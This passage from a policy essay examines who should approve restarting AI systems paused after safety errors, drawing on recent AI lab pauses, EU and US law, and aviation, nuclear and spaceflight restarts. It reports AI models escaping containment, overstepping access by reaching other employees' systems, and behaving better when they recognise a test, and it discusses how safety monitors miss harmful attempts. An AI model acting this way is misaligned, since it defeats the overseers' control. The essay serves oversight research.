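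Mowshowitz thinks this would be far ahead of current practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also wants an attempt at misaligned behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up.

Counting attempts matters in the invented case too. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 harmful acts and the monitor stops 950. A company that records only the 50 that succeeded will underestimate its agent's tendency to cause harm by a factor of 20. If a fault later disables the monitor, the next 1,000 attempts could all succeed.

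These guidelines are not yet a complete procedure for restarting. OpenAI called them initial and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. They cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's statement on the October restart, as quoted by The Tribune, describes security tests and repairs but does not mention a safety case.

### Who inside OpenAI can refuse

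Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI evaluates the safeguards together in its safety reviews before internal use and before release, because a model in training depends mainly on containment and monitoring, while one with wider access depends more on alignment. The decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group isn't guaranteed to see every one.

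The stage reviews also may not cover restarts. After a pause, a model may return to the stage it was in. If OpenAI applies the rule only when a model advances, that restart needs no new review. OpenAI could fix this by treating every safety pause as a move back to the stage before, so that a restart would count as an advance.

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting the release of a new model, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. On safety and security matters, the for-profit company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on that board.

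That gives the committee some distance from the managers who want to restart. But the committee can halt a release only if it learns of a problem and acts in time, whereas a rule requiring its consent would block each release until it agreed. The terms also mention releases, while most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 affected training or internal research. The committee's oversight of safeguards may cover those activities, but its authority to stop training from restarting is less explicit.

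Before the summer's incidents, researchers at Oxford and SaferAI noticed a similar imbalance in what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their controls on internal coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that they found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit had finished, but none responsible for withdrawing it. The companies may have assigned that responsibility without publishing it. OpenAI's September guidelines have since named approvers for training runs, which fills part of the gap.

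The same study describes a problem that a restart can introduce. A new version of a model behaves differently as soon as it is deployed, but the monitor applies rules written for the old version until somebody updates them. If the invented company improves its agent during the pause, testing the repaired monitor on the old agent's transcripts is not enough.

OpenAI ran a related check before returning one model to internal use. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to connect to parts of the system that belonged to other employees while looking for a missing resource.

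Replaying known failures is a sensible first test, because safeguards that miss them again are clearly inadequate. Passing is weaker evidence that the safeguards will catch failures nobody has seen, because the engineers knew about these incidents when they built the new safeguards. In this respect the test resembles the 400 contaminated transcripts in the invented case. A reviewer should add situations the engineers have never seen, and have someone outside the team judge which misses are minor.

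### Anthropic's open-ended delay

In November, Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from that month to January. The delay is unusual because it has a planned end date but no incident to investigate. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

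In the essay announcing the delay, he argued that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thought the industry had to slow down enough to make AI safe. A six-week delay can serve that purpose only if Anthropic is willing to miss its January date. Because the date is public, missing it could embarrass the company, but outsiders can also ask what the company has achieved by then.

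Scripps News reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. A waiting period is easy to check, unlike satisfaction with safety progress. Waiting alone doesn't make a model safer, but a reviewer could use the time to test it. The testing would improve safety only if someone acted on the results.

Investors did not seem to react badly to the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a share price, especially less than two weeks after a company's stock market debut, so the rise doesn't show that the delay had no financial cost. But it does suggest that developers should not assume their shareholders will object to a delay.

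### What the European Union can forbid

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power that no outside reviewer has. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

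The Commission could keep a faulty model off the European market even if its developer wanted to bring it back. If the developer offered commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission could make them binding. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a company from resuming a training run in California. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate risks from development as well as from use, but the Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw and recall models apply to those on the market.

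The Act does not say what to do about an error in a safety case. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident or signs that its assessment was materially inaccurate.

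If the Code applied to the agent in the invented case, the contaminated test would trigger an update, because the corrected catch rate of 92% puts the agent over the company's limit. A typing error that changed 950 to 948 would not trigger one, since the agent would still pass. When the company deliberately changes a model, under the Code it should finish any necessary update before making the changed version available, which could delay the return of a repaired model.

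The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test many of these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. But it does not require the evaluators' approval to end a pause. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission can intervene if it disagrees.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet these duties and those in California. Its risk process applies to models the company has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight, so it may not cover an error that affects only a training run. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, for its most capable models, OpenAI commits to reconsider at least every six months whether its EU reports need updating.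 This review can catch an error that nobody reported, but it may be too slow for one that is already causing harm.

### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must say how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to commission an independent review. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

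Discovering an error does not trigger an outside review either. Developers have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but a contaminated test is neither of these. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Once the invented company knew about the contamination, it would struggle to justify repeating the 95% figure in a public statement about such risks.

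SB 53 could make a restart rule binding if a developer chose to adopt one. If a company's published framework said it would not resume a paused deployment without an outside reviewer's approval, resuming without that approval would breach the framework, and the state could seek a civil penalty. But the company could amend the framework if it published the change and its reasons, and the threat of a penalty gives it a reason not to make the promise at all.

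New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's approach closely. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California requires, but it does not require outside approval before a restart. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

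Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should do the checking. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, with some legal protection for certified developers. An organisation could have pressured a developer by withdrawing its certificate after an error, but certification was voluntary, so losing it would not have barred the developer from restarting. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. The bill would have helped developers find a qualified reviewer but would not have required them to hire one.

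The federal government has intervened more directly, though without clear rules. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable in June 2026 because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be limited to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The essay calls this a licensing system in practice, although an executive order described the testing programme as voluntary.

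An outsider with enough political power can block a release. But the essay's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get approval. Without knowing that, a developer can't plan a re-verification, and a reviewer can't tell whether the evidence is sufficient. Anthropic was again releasing updates to its Fable models later in the year.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to police themselves. According to an Associated Press report that month, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so it provides for some outside review. But it does not supply the missing standard. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, and no published account of it describes an auditor's veto or a review triggered by an error.

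A court could also stop a developer. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards approved by a third party. Mowshowitz did not know whether the lawsuit had merit, and noted that some commentators expected it to conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Such an order would have effectively made outside approval a condition for restarting, but a judge would have had to decide who was qualified to give it.

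### Proposals to let someone else decide

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists independent verification of safety claims and a "power to stop" among the gaps in UK regulation. The government's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop technical standards but is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

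In his November essay, Amodei called for binding rules that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and would ban training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he also wants the law to require risk assessments. If a failed test were enough to keep a model paused, a licensed tester could provide the outside check that the pauses of 2026 lacked.

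OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal a few hours later. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor how the model works. OpenAI did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments might play.

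It suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the limit. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

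A limit based on capability would miss many errors. The invented company's agent was equally capable before and after the contamination was found, and only the evidence about the monitor changed. A rule for restarts would have to apply whenever a safety case loses essential support, even if the model has not crossed a new threshold.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes US regulation under which government agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. Independent examiners inside the companies would verify the safeguards, as federal supervisors do at major banks and nuclear plants. The company would no longer choose its own limit, so in the invented case it could not get its agent to pass by raising the limit from 60 missed acts to 100.

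Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a private standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it would set benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and help developers test models before release. In September the companies were still considering whether it should assess models itself. The reported plan did not include the power to forbid a release or a restart.

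Such a body could still make restarts easier to judge by defining what evidence a company needs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed something stronger, a US-backed organisation that could resemble FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can suspend or expel its members, and most firms can't sell securities to the public without belonging to it. A voluntary AI body would lack that power over a developer that left or never joined. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

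## Restarts after safety errors in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

OpenAI and Anthropic ended their 2026 pauses without needing anyone's permission. In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground or a reactor shut until it is satisfied that the owner or manufacturer has corrected an error. Regulators had to approve the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, but NASA decided for itself when to fly the Space Shuttle again after losing Columbia. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 differs from these examples because an independent adviser had failed to stop a bad safety case before the accident.

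### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, made the control column feel lighter in some manoeuvres than US rules allow. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to lower the nose. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, a single bad sensor was so dangerous because MCAS could act repeatedly (FAA (2020)). Pilots could counter it with a switch, but five seconds after they released the switch,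 MCAS acted again. Each time, it moved the tail surface further by a fixed amount, until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

Boeing's safety assessment did not cover the version of MCAS, a flight-control function of the 737 MAX, that the airlines flew. Boeing had analysed Revision C of the MCAS requirements, under which the function worked only at high speeds, as it did on a military tanker. During flight tests Boeing extended it to low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had considered high speeds the critical case and saw no need for a new analysis. The review panel had 29 members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

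The assessment also contained bad inferences. Boeing assumed that the pilots would restore the aircraft's balance after each false activation, so it concluded that several activations were no worse than one. Its analysis of sensor failures covered only a worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore never examined the effect of a false reading from one sensor, which occurred in both accidents.

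The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it knew too little about MCAS to see a reason to. It had delegated much of the certification work to a unit of Boeing employees acting on its behalf. At first it kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff to review, but it later delegated those too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing this work. Its members believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

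After the first crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 7 November 2018 it ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure if the tail surface moved by itself, and told Boeing to work on the software. Four months later a second aircraft crashed. The procedure relied on pilots recognising the problem and reacting in time, the same assumption that had failed in the first accident.

#### The FAA's second review

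The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. This time it delegated none of the decisions about whether the MCAS changes complied with its rules. More than 40 staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. They carried out about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing. Although the FAA made the compliance decisions itself, most of its test evidence came from Boeing.

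The FAA also set up a Technical Advisory Board. Its members were FAA specialists who had not worked on the original certification, together with experts from NASA, the US Air Force and a government transport research centre. The board gave the FAA and Boeing 11 tasks and closed each one only after accepting the result. For example, after Boeing made an error in a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident), the board required a full analysis of how the error had arisen. The FAA writes that the board's conclusions "directly informed" its decisions on MCAS. The multinational panel had no such role because the FAA had asked it to examine the original certification, not the restart.

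The review found problems that had not caused the accidents. One was a very unlikely failure in the flight-control computer that would have required pilots to react quickly. Another was wiring that did not meet the FAA's rules on separation. Boeing changed the software and the wiring.

Boeing changed the software several times during the review, which invalidated at least one earlier conclusion. An FAA board had tested an early version of the repair and provisionally decided that pilots needed only ground training, on the condition that Boeing did not change the design again. Boeing did change it, so the board had to reassess training. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union decided that pilots also needed simulator training.

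After the FAA lifted its grounding order, airlines had to install the software, alter the wiring, test both sensors on every aircraft and train their pilots before resuming 737 MAX flights. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency also planned to inspect in person each aircraft built since the grounding before certifying it, and to approve each US airline's training programme.

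#### The European regulator's own review

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required its own review of the design rather than simply accepting the FAA's conclusion. It had relied increasingly on the FAA under a 2011 agreement, and during the original approval nobody had adequately pointed out to it that MCAS was new or critical. Wings Magazine reports that within days of the grounding EASA set four conditions for a return to service: EASA had to understand the accidents sufficiently; it had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory; it had to complete its own extended design review; and pilots had to be adequately trained.

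About 20 EASA experts worked on the review for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says they began with MCAS but soon widened the review to the whole flight-control system. EASA writes that the wider review uncovered the wiring risk, while the FAA writes that Boeing determined that the wiring did not comply. Either way, a review limited to MCAS could have missed the problem.

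EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said that the agency had carried out its own flight tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us" (quoted in AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). The exception was one type of failure, for which EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. EASA disclosed this in a footnote and committed to completing the work after the aircraft returned to service.

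The FAA and EASA had the same data from Boeing but disagreed about one of the repairs. A false sensor reading can set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the noise and vibration distract the crew. EASA wanted pilots to be able to silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA ran 42 simulator tests and found that pilots could not reach the breaker with their harnesses properly fastened, and that pulling the wrong breaker could create a new hazard. EASA included the step in its procedure, and the FAA left it out.

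### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was shut from 2002 to 2004 because corrosion had damaged its reactor head, the lid of the steel vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rated the finding "red", the most serious of its four grades. On 29 April 2002 it announced that it would supervise the plant under Inspection Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for overseeing the restart of plants with serious safety problems.

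The procedure begins with an oversight panel. The Davis-Besse panel had eight members, including a reactor risk analyst and the agency's senior resident inspector at the plant, according to its charter (NRC). All of them worked for the NRC, so the panel was independent of the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, but not of the agency that had supervised the plant while the corrosion developed.

On 16 August 2002 the panel issued a restart checklist. Over the next five weeks it held two meetings with FirstEnergy about the company's progress and two to inform local residents, as the NRC's list of meetings shows. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy had to replace or repair the damaged part and also show that it had dealt with problems in the plant's management and safety culture.

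The panel worked through the list one item at a time and recorded in writing why it considered each item closed. Grobe's *Minutes of Internal Meeting of the Davis-Besse Oversight Panel* shows that some items were still being settled in February 2004. FirstEnergy had hoped to restart the reactor in April 2003, so meeting the NRC's conditions had already delayed the restart by many months.

Under the 2006 edition of the procedure (NRC, 2006), an order or letter can specify what the operator must do to get approval. The head of the NRC's regional office, not the panel, then decides whether to allow the restart, and the director of the NRC's reactor office has to agree. A more recent edition also requires agreement from a deputy executive director.

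FirstEnergy also carried out its own readiness review, which covered the equipment, how the plant was run and the safety culture. If the start-up was interrupted and the reactor returned to a lower operating mode, staff had to repeat the review before trying again.

The NRC kept the panel in place for more than a year after the restart and closed it on 19 May 2005, according to the NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2005*. The NRC also required independent assessments of the plant during normal operation, which were particularly useful for checking the safety culture. An inspector can measure a new reactor head before the restart, but safety culture is harder to judge then, because staff who readily report problems while the plant is shut and under scrutiny may stop when managers want it to produce electricity.

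### The Space Shuttle after Columbia

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Seven months later, an accident investigation board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight.

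NASA's administrator appointed an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to judge whether the agency had done so. The group concluded in its *Executive Summary* (2005) that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15. The other three were to stop the tank from shedding debris, make the shuttle better able to withstand debris, and develop a way to repair damage in orbit. Spaceflight Now called them the three most critical recommendations. Meeting 12 out of 15 sounds better than it was, because the three unmet recommendations addressed the dangers that had destroyed Columbia.

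One of the failures resulted from work that met its specification. The tank's engineers worked hard to meet the limits they were given on how much debris it could shed. NASA later found that the shuttle could withstand less debris than had been assumed when those limits were set. NASA also abandoned a long-term plan to strengthen the shuttle after the president decided to retire the fleet by 2010.

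The Task Group wrote that the tank "will always shed debris", perhaps in pieces large enough to do serious damage. It had no power to stop the flight, and it refused to say whether the shuttle was safe because it considered that judgment NASA's responsibility. It also warned readers not to infer from the three unmet conditions that the shuttle was unsafe. NASA accepted the remaining risk and launched Discovery in July 2005.

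Discovery's tank shed foam again. Engineers had expected the largest pieces to be about the size of a marshmallow, but several were bigger than NASA considered safe, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. Discovery landed safely. In August some members of the Task Group criticised NASA's leaders for signalling that rigorous management "was not required".

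Besides repairing the tank, NASA had added cameras to look for damage, a boom-mounted sensor to inspect the wings, and a plan for the crew to wait for rescue aboard the International Space Station. These measures improved the astronauts' chances of surviving another foam strike. NASA still described the first two missions as test flights, though the Task Group noted that they were planned as much to service the space station as to conduct tests.

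Besides the foam problem, the accident board found that NASA had not properly tested the devices that catch a large bolt when the booster rockets separate. Tests showed a safety factor of 0.956, but the specification required 1.4. A factor below 1 means that a part is weaker than the load it is expected to bear. The board also found that staff at the Kennedy Space Center had started to label some loose objects "processing debris" instead of "foreign object debris". Both kinds can be dangerous, and NASA dropped the new label.

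### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that fuel had touched a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew could not reach.

RAF Nimrod XV230 had a recent safety case when it was lost. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written the case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the loss. He concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had existed for years, and that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Parallel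 Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces these findings.

*The Nimrod Review*, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the main dangers. It held BAE Systems substantially responsible and QinetiQ partly to blame. Having an independent adviser may even have made matters worse if it gave officials more confidence in a document that nobody had checked properly.

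Haddon-Cave could only recommend changes. In a statement more than three years after the Nimrod accident, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including those for a new independent authority for military airworthiness and a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

### What made the checks effective

The table compares the three restarts. It leaves out the Nimrod, where the failed check came before the accident.

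| Restart | Who checked | Could they prevent it? | Conditions | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX in the United States | FAA, with a Technical Advisory Board | Yes | Approved design, changes to every aircraft, pilot training | FAA inspection of each newly built aircraft |
| 737 MAX in Europe | EASA | Yes | Four, set within days of the grounding | Unfinished tests and further improvements by Boeing |
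| Davis-Besse | NRC panel | Yes, through the NRC | Restart checklist issued during the shutdown | Panel for over a year, and independent assessments |
| Space Shuttle | Return to Flight Task Group | No | 15, set by the accident board | Inspection for damage during flight |

The power to refuse a restart seems to have mattered. FirstEnergy missed its target date by almost a year, whereas NASA flew with three conditions unmet. But three restarts are too few to show how much difference this power made, and NASA's problem was unusually hard. The Task Group thought that a few of the accident board's recommendations bordered on the impossible, so a regulator with a veto might have granted an exception or ended the shuttle programme early.

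Authority is also of little use to a regulator that doesn't understand what it is approving. The FAA had the same authority when it certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as when it cleared the plane to fly again in 2020. Between those two decisions, it took back the work it had delegated and assigned many more people to do it.

The accident board had set the conditions for the Space Shuttle's return to flight in advance, so NASA could not quietly drop the three it failed to meet. The Task Group couldn't enforce the conditions, but the public knew before the launch which ones NASA had not met. Setting conditions early works less well when they are vague. One of EASA's conditions was that it "sufficiently" understand the accidents, and it decided that it did while Ethiopia was still investigating the second crash. That decision may have been right, but an outsider couldn't have checked it against the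 condition.

In all three restarts, reviewers looked beyond the direct cause and found the unsafe wiring on the 737 MAX, the weak bolt catchers on the shuttle and the management problems at Davis-Besse. This supports searching more widely after an error, although, as with Anthropic's search, reviewers might have found as many faults if they had searched when no error had occurred.

The later checks served different purposes. The FAA's inspections confirmed that each aircraft had received a repair the agency already trusted. At Davis-Besse, continued oversight tested something that nobody could fully establish in advance. NASA discovered only on its first flight after repairs, with a crew on board, that one of the repairs had failed.

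### How far the comparison with AI holds

Reviewers of the 737 MAX could check the plane against detailed rules. The wiring was a fault because a regulation set a minimum distance between certain wires, and MCAS existed because another regulation specified how the controls had to feel. AI has few standards of this kind. In the invented case, the company chose its own limit of 60 missed acts, and a reviewer who thinks the limit should be 20 has no rule to cite.

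Aviation's standards were weakest on complex software and how people respond to it, the areas where aircraft most resemble AI systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some FAA guidance was out of date, including guidance on how quickly pilots notice and react to failures. It also warned that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, following every rule does not ensure safety. Rules as detailed as aviation's would therefore not be enough for AI developers, who would also need evidence that people can supervise a model in the way its safety case assumes.

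Speed is a bigger difference. The 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 616 days, while OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days. A review that took 20 months would probably finish after the developer had replaced the model. But some repairs are much faster in AI. A company can replace every copy of a faulty monitor at once, without rewiring hundreds of machines. A test of one copy also applies to the others if they run in the same setting.

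Frequent changes also make it harder to limit a review. Under the FAA's rules for modified aircraft, a manufacturer has to reassess only the parts that a change affects. The multinational panel thought this approach worked for separate changes but missed their combined effects. The rule is harder to apply to an AI model, because further training can alter behaviour unrelated to the training's purpose. A reviewer may be able to leave the company's network controls out of a new review, but she can't assume that any of the model's abilities or behaviours have stayed the same.

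It is also easier to inspect a reactor head for corrosion than to inspect a model's motives, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. But AI researchers have one advantage over accident investigators, because they can rerun a model from a chosen point in a transcript, as Anthropic's researchers did after the company's hacking incidents.

Another difference is that the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people and left wreckage and flight data, so hardly anyone could argue that the aircraft should keep flying. Most errors in an AI safety case will be more like the 400 contaminated transcripts, with no victims and no agreement that anything serious has happened. This makes a long pause harder to justify, but it also means the developer may be able to correct the error before anyone is hurt, as Boeing could have done if it had analysed Revision E.

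Finally, AI has few qualified reviewers. METR's November review of Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, compared with more than 60,000 at the FAA. The tasks differed, since METR was assessing one kind of risk and the FAA was approving a redesigned aircraft. But no AI evaluator could easily assign 40 specialists to one model for 20 months, and several companies might need a review at the same time.

Aviation regulators have also had too few reviewers. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about two technical staff for each of the company's aircraft programmes, so the agency let Boeing's employees do much of the checking. An understaffed AI regulator or evaluator would be tempted to do the same. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA borrowed more reviewers from NASA, the Air Force and other countries' regulators. AI evaluators could also share staff, though many of the people they borrowed would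 have ties to developers.

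## A procedure for re-verification before a restart

No AI developer has reported putting a repaired safety case through a full outside check before a restart. But most of the steps in such a check have already been carried out, either at an AI company or in an industry that had to return an aircraft, a reactor or a spacecraft to service. In the table, a step is "existing" if an AI developer has done it at least once, "borrowed" if it comes from another industry, and "proposed" if people have only recommended it.

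| Step | Status | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell the reviewers about the error | Existing, but voluntary | OpenAI showed Redwood its draft findings on accidental grading |
| 2. Agree on scope and access in writing | Existing | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
| 3. Fix the restart conditions before anyone sees new results | Borrowed | The restart checklist at Davis-Besse |
| 4. Repair the fault and its cause | Existing | OpenAI's repairs to its research environments |
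| 5. Have reviewers rerun the decisive tests | Borrowed | The European regulator's own flight tests of the 737 MAX |
| 6. Publish written findings, with dissents, before the decision | Borrowed | The Task Group's report before the Space Shuttle's next launch |
| 7. Decide | Existing inside companies, borrowed where an outsider can refuse | The FAA's clearance of the 737 MAX |
| 8. Resume in stages | Existing | OpenAI's smaller training runs before its largest |
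| 9. Name the events that reopen the pause | Proposed | Review findings that lapse when their assumptions fail |

### Notice, scope and restart conditions

The developer should tell the reviewers as soon as it has confirmed the error, even if it can't yet explain what went wrong. If the invented company waited until it had repaired its monitor, it might already have deleted the February version that the reviewer needs for comparison. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after events such as serious incidents, as well as regular ones, but no developer is known to have promised a review after an error in a safety case.

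The written agreement should list the claims, records and staff that the reviewer can examine. It should also let her widen the scope if she finds something unexpected, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits in general. Without that right, she could discover a second contaminated folder and have no authority to open it.

The restart conditions have to come before the new results, because otherwise the company can choose a standard that its monitor has already met. If the monitor missed 24 of 500 transcripts, a manager could argue that 4.8% is comfortably below the 6% that the company's limit allows. As the next part shows, 24 misses would be too many. The company and the reviewer in the invented case agree on five conditions:

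- The monitor misses at most 21 of 500 new harmful transcripts, which the reviewer writes.
- It raises an alarm on at most 1% of harmless transcripts. Without this condition, a monitor that flagged everything would pass.
- The company's records show that the trial tasks behind claim B were not in the agent's training data, and that staff counted harmful attempts by reading the transcripts.
- Training jobs can no longer read the folder that holds test material.
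- Staff can stop the agent within one minute of an alarm, while the reviewer watches.

The last condition is needed because detection is useless if nobody acts on it. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes such a failure at OpenAI on 20 September. OpenAI's published summary of its safety case gave two assumptions, that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitor flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Re-checking only the two stated assumptions would have missed this fault.

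Anthropic's condition for ending its current delay is that Amodei is satisfied with its progress, which is much harder to check. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), he said the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. An outsider can't tell how many remain or how serious they are.

The conditions should also cover what happens if the developer can't meet them, including whether it will retire the model. OpenAI chose not to resume training the model that escaped in September and planned a fresh run instead. Zinner reports that the model's training had already penalised the escape correctly, so OpenAI had no obvious scoring mistake to fix.

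### The test of the repaired monitor

The hypothetical company retrains its monitor without any of the test transcripts. The reviewer writes 500 new transcripts and keeps them where the engineers can't read them. The monitor misses 20, or 4%. If the agent makes 1,000 harmful attempts per million tasks, the best estimate is that the monitor will miss 40 of them.

The monitor may have been lucky, so the reviewer calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound on its true miss rate. This is the rate at which a result as good as 20 misses, or better, would occur only 5% of the time. Call it p. It is the solution of

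Σ C(500, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, with k running from 0 to 20,

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k transcripts from 500. The answer is about 5.8%, which means up to 58 missed acts per million tasks, just within the limit of 60. With 21 misses the bound would still be slightly below 6%, but with 22 it would be above, so the company set its condition at 21.

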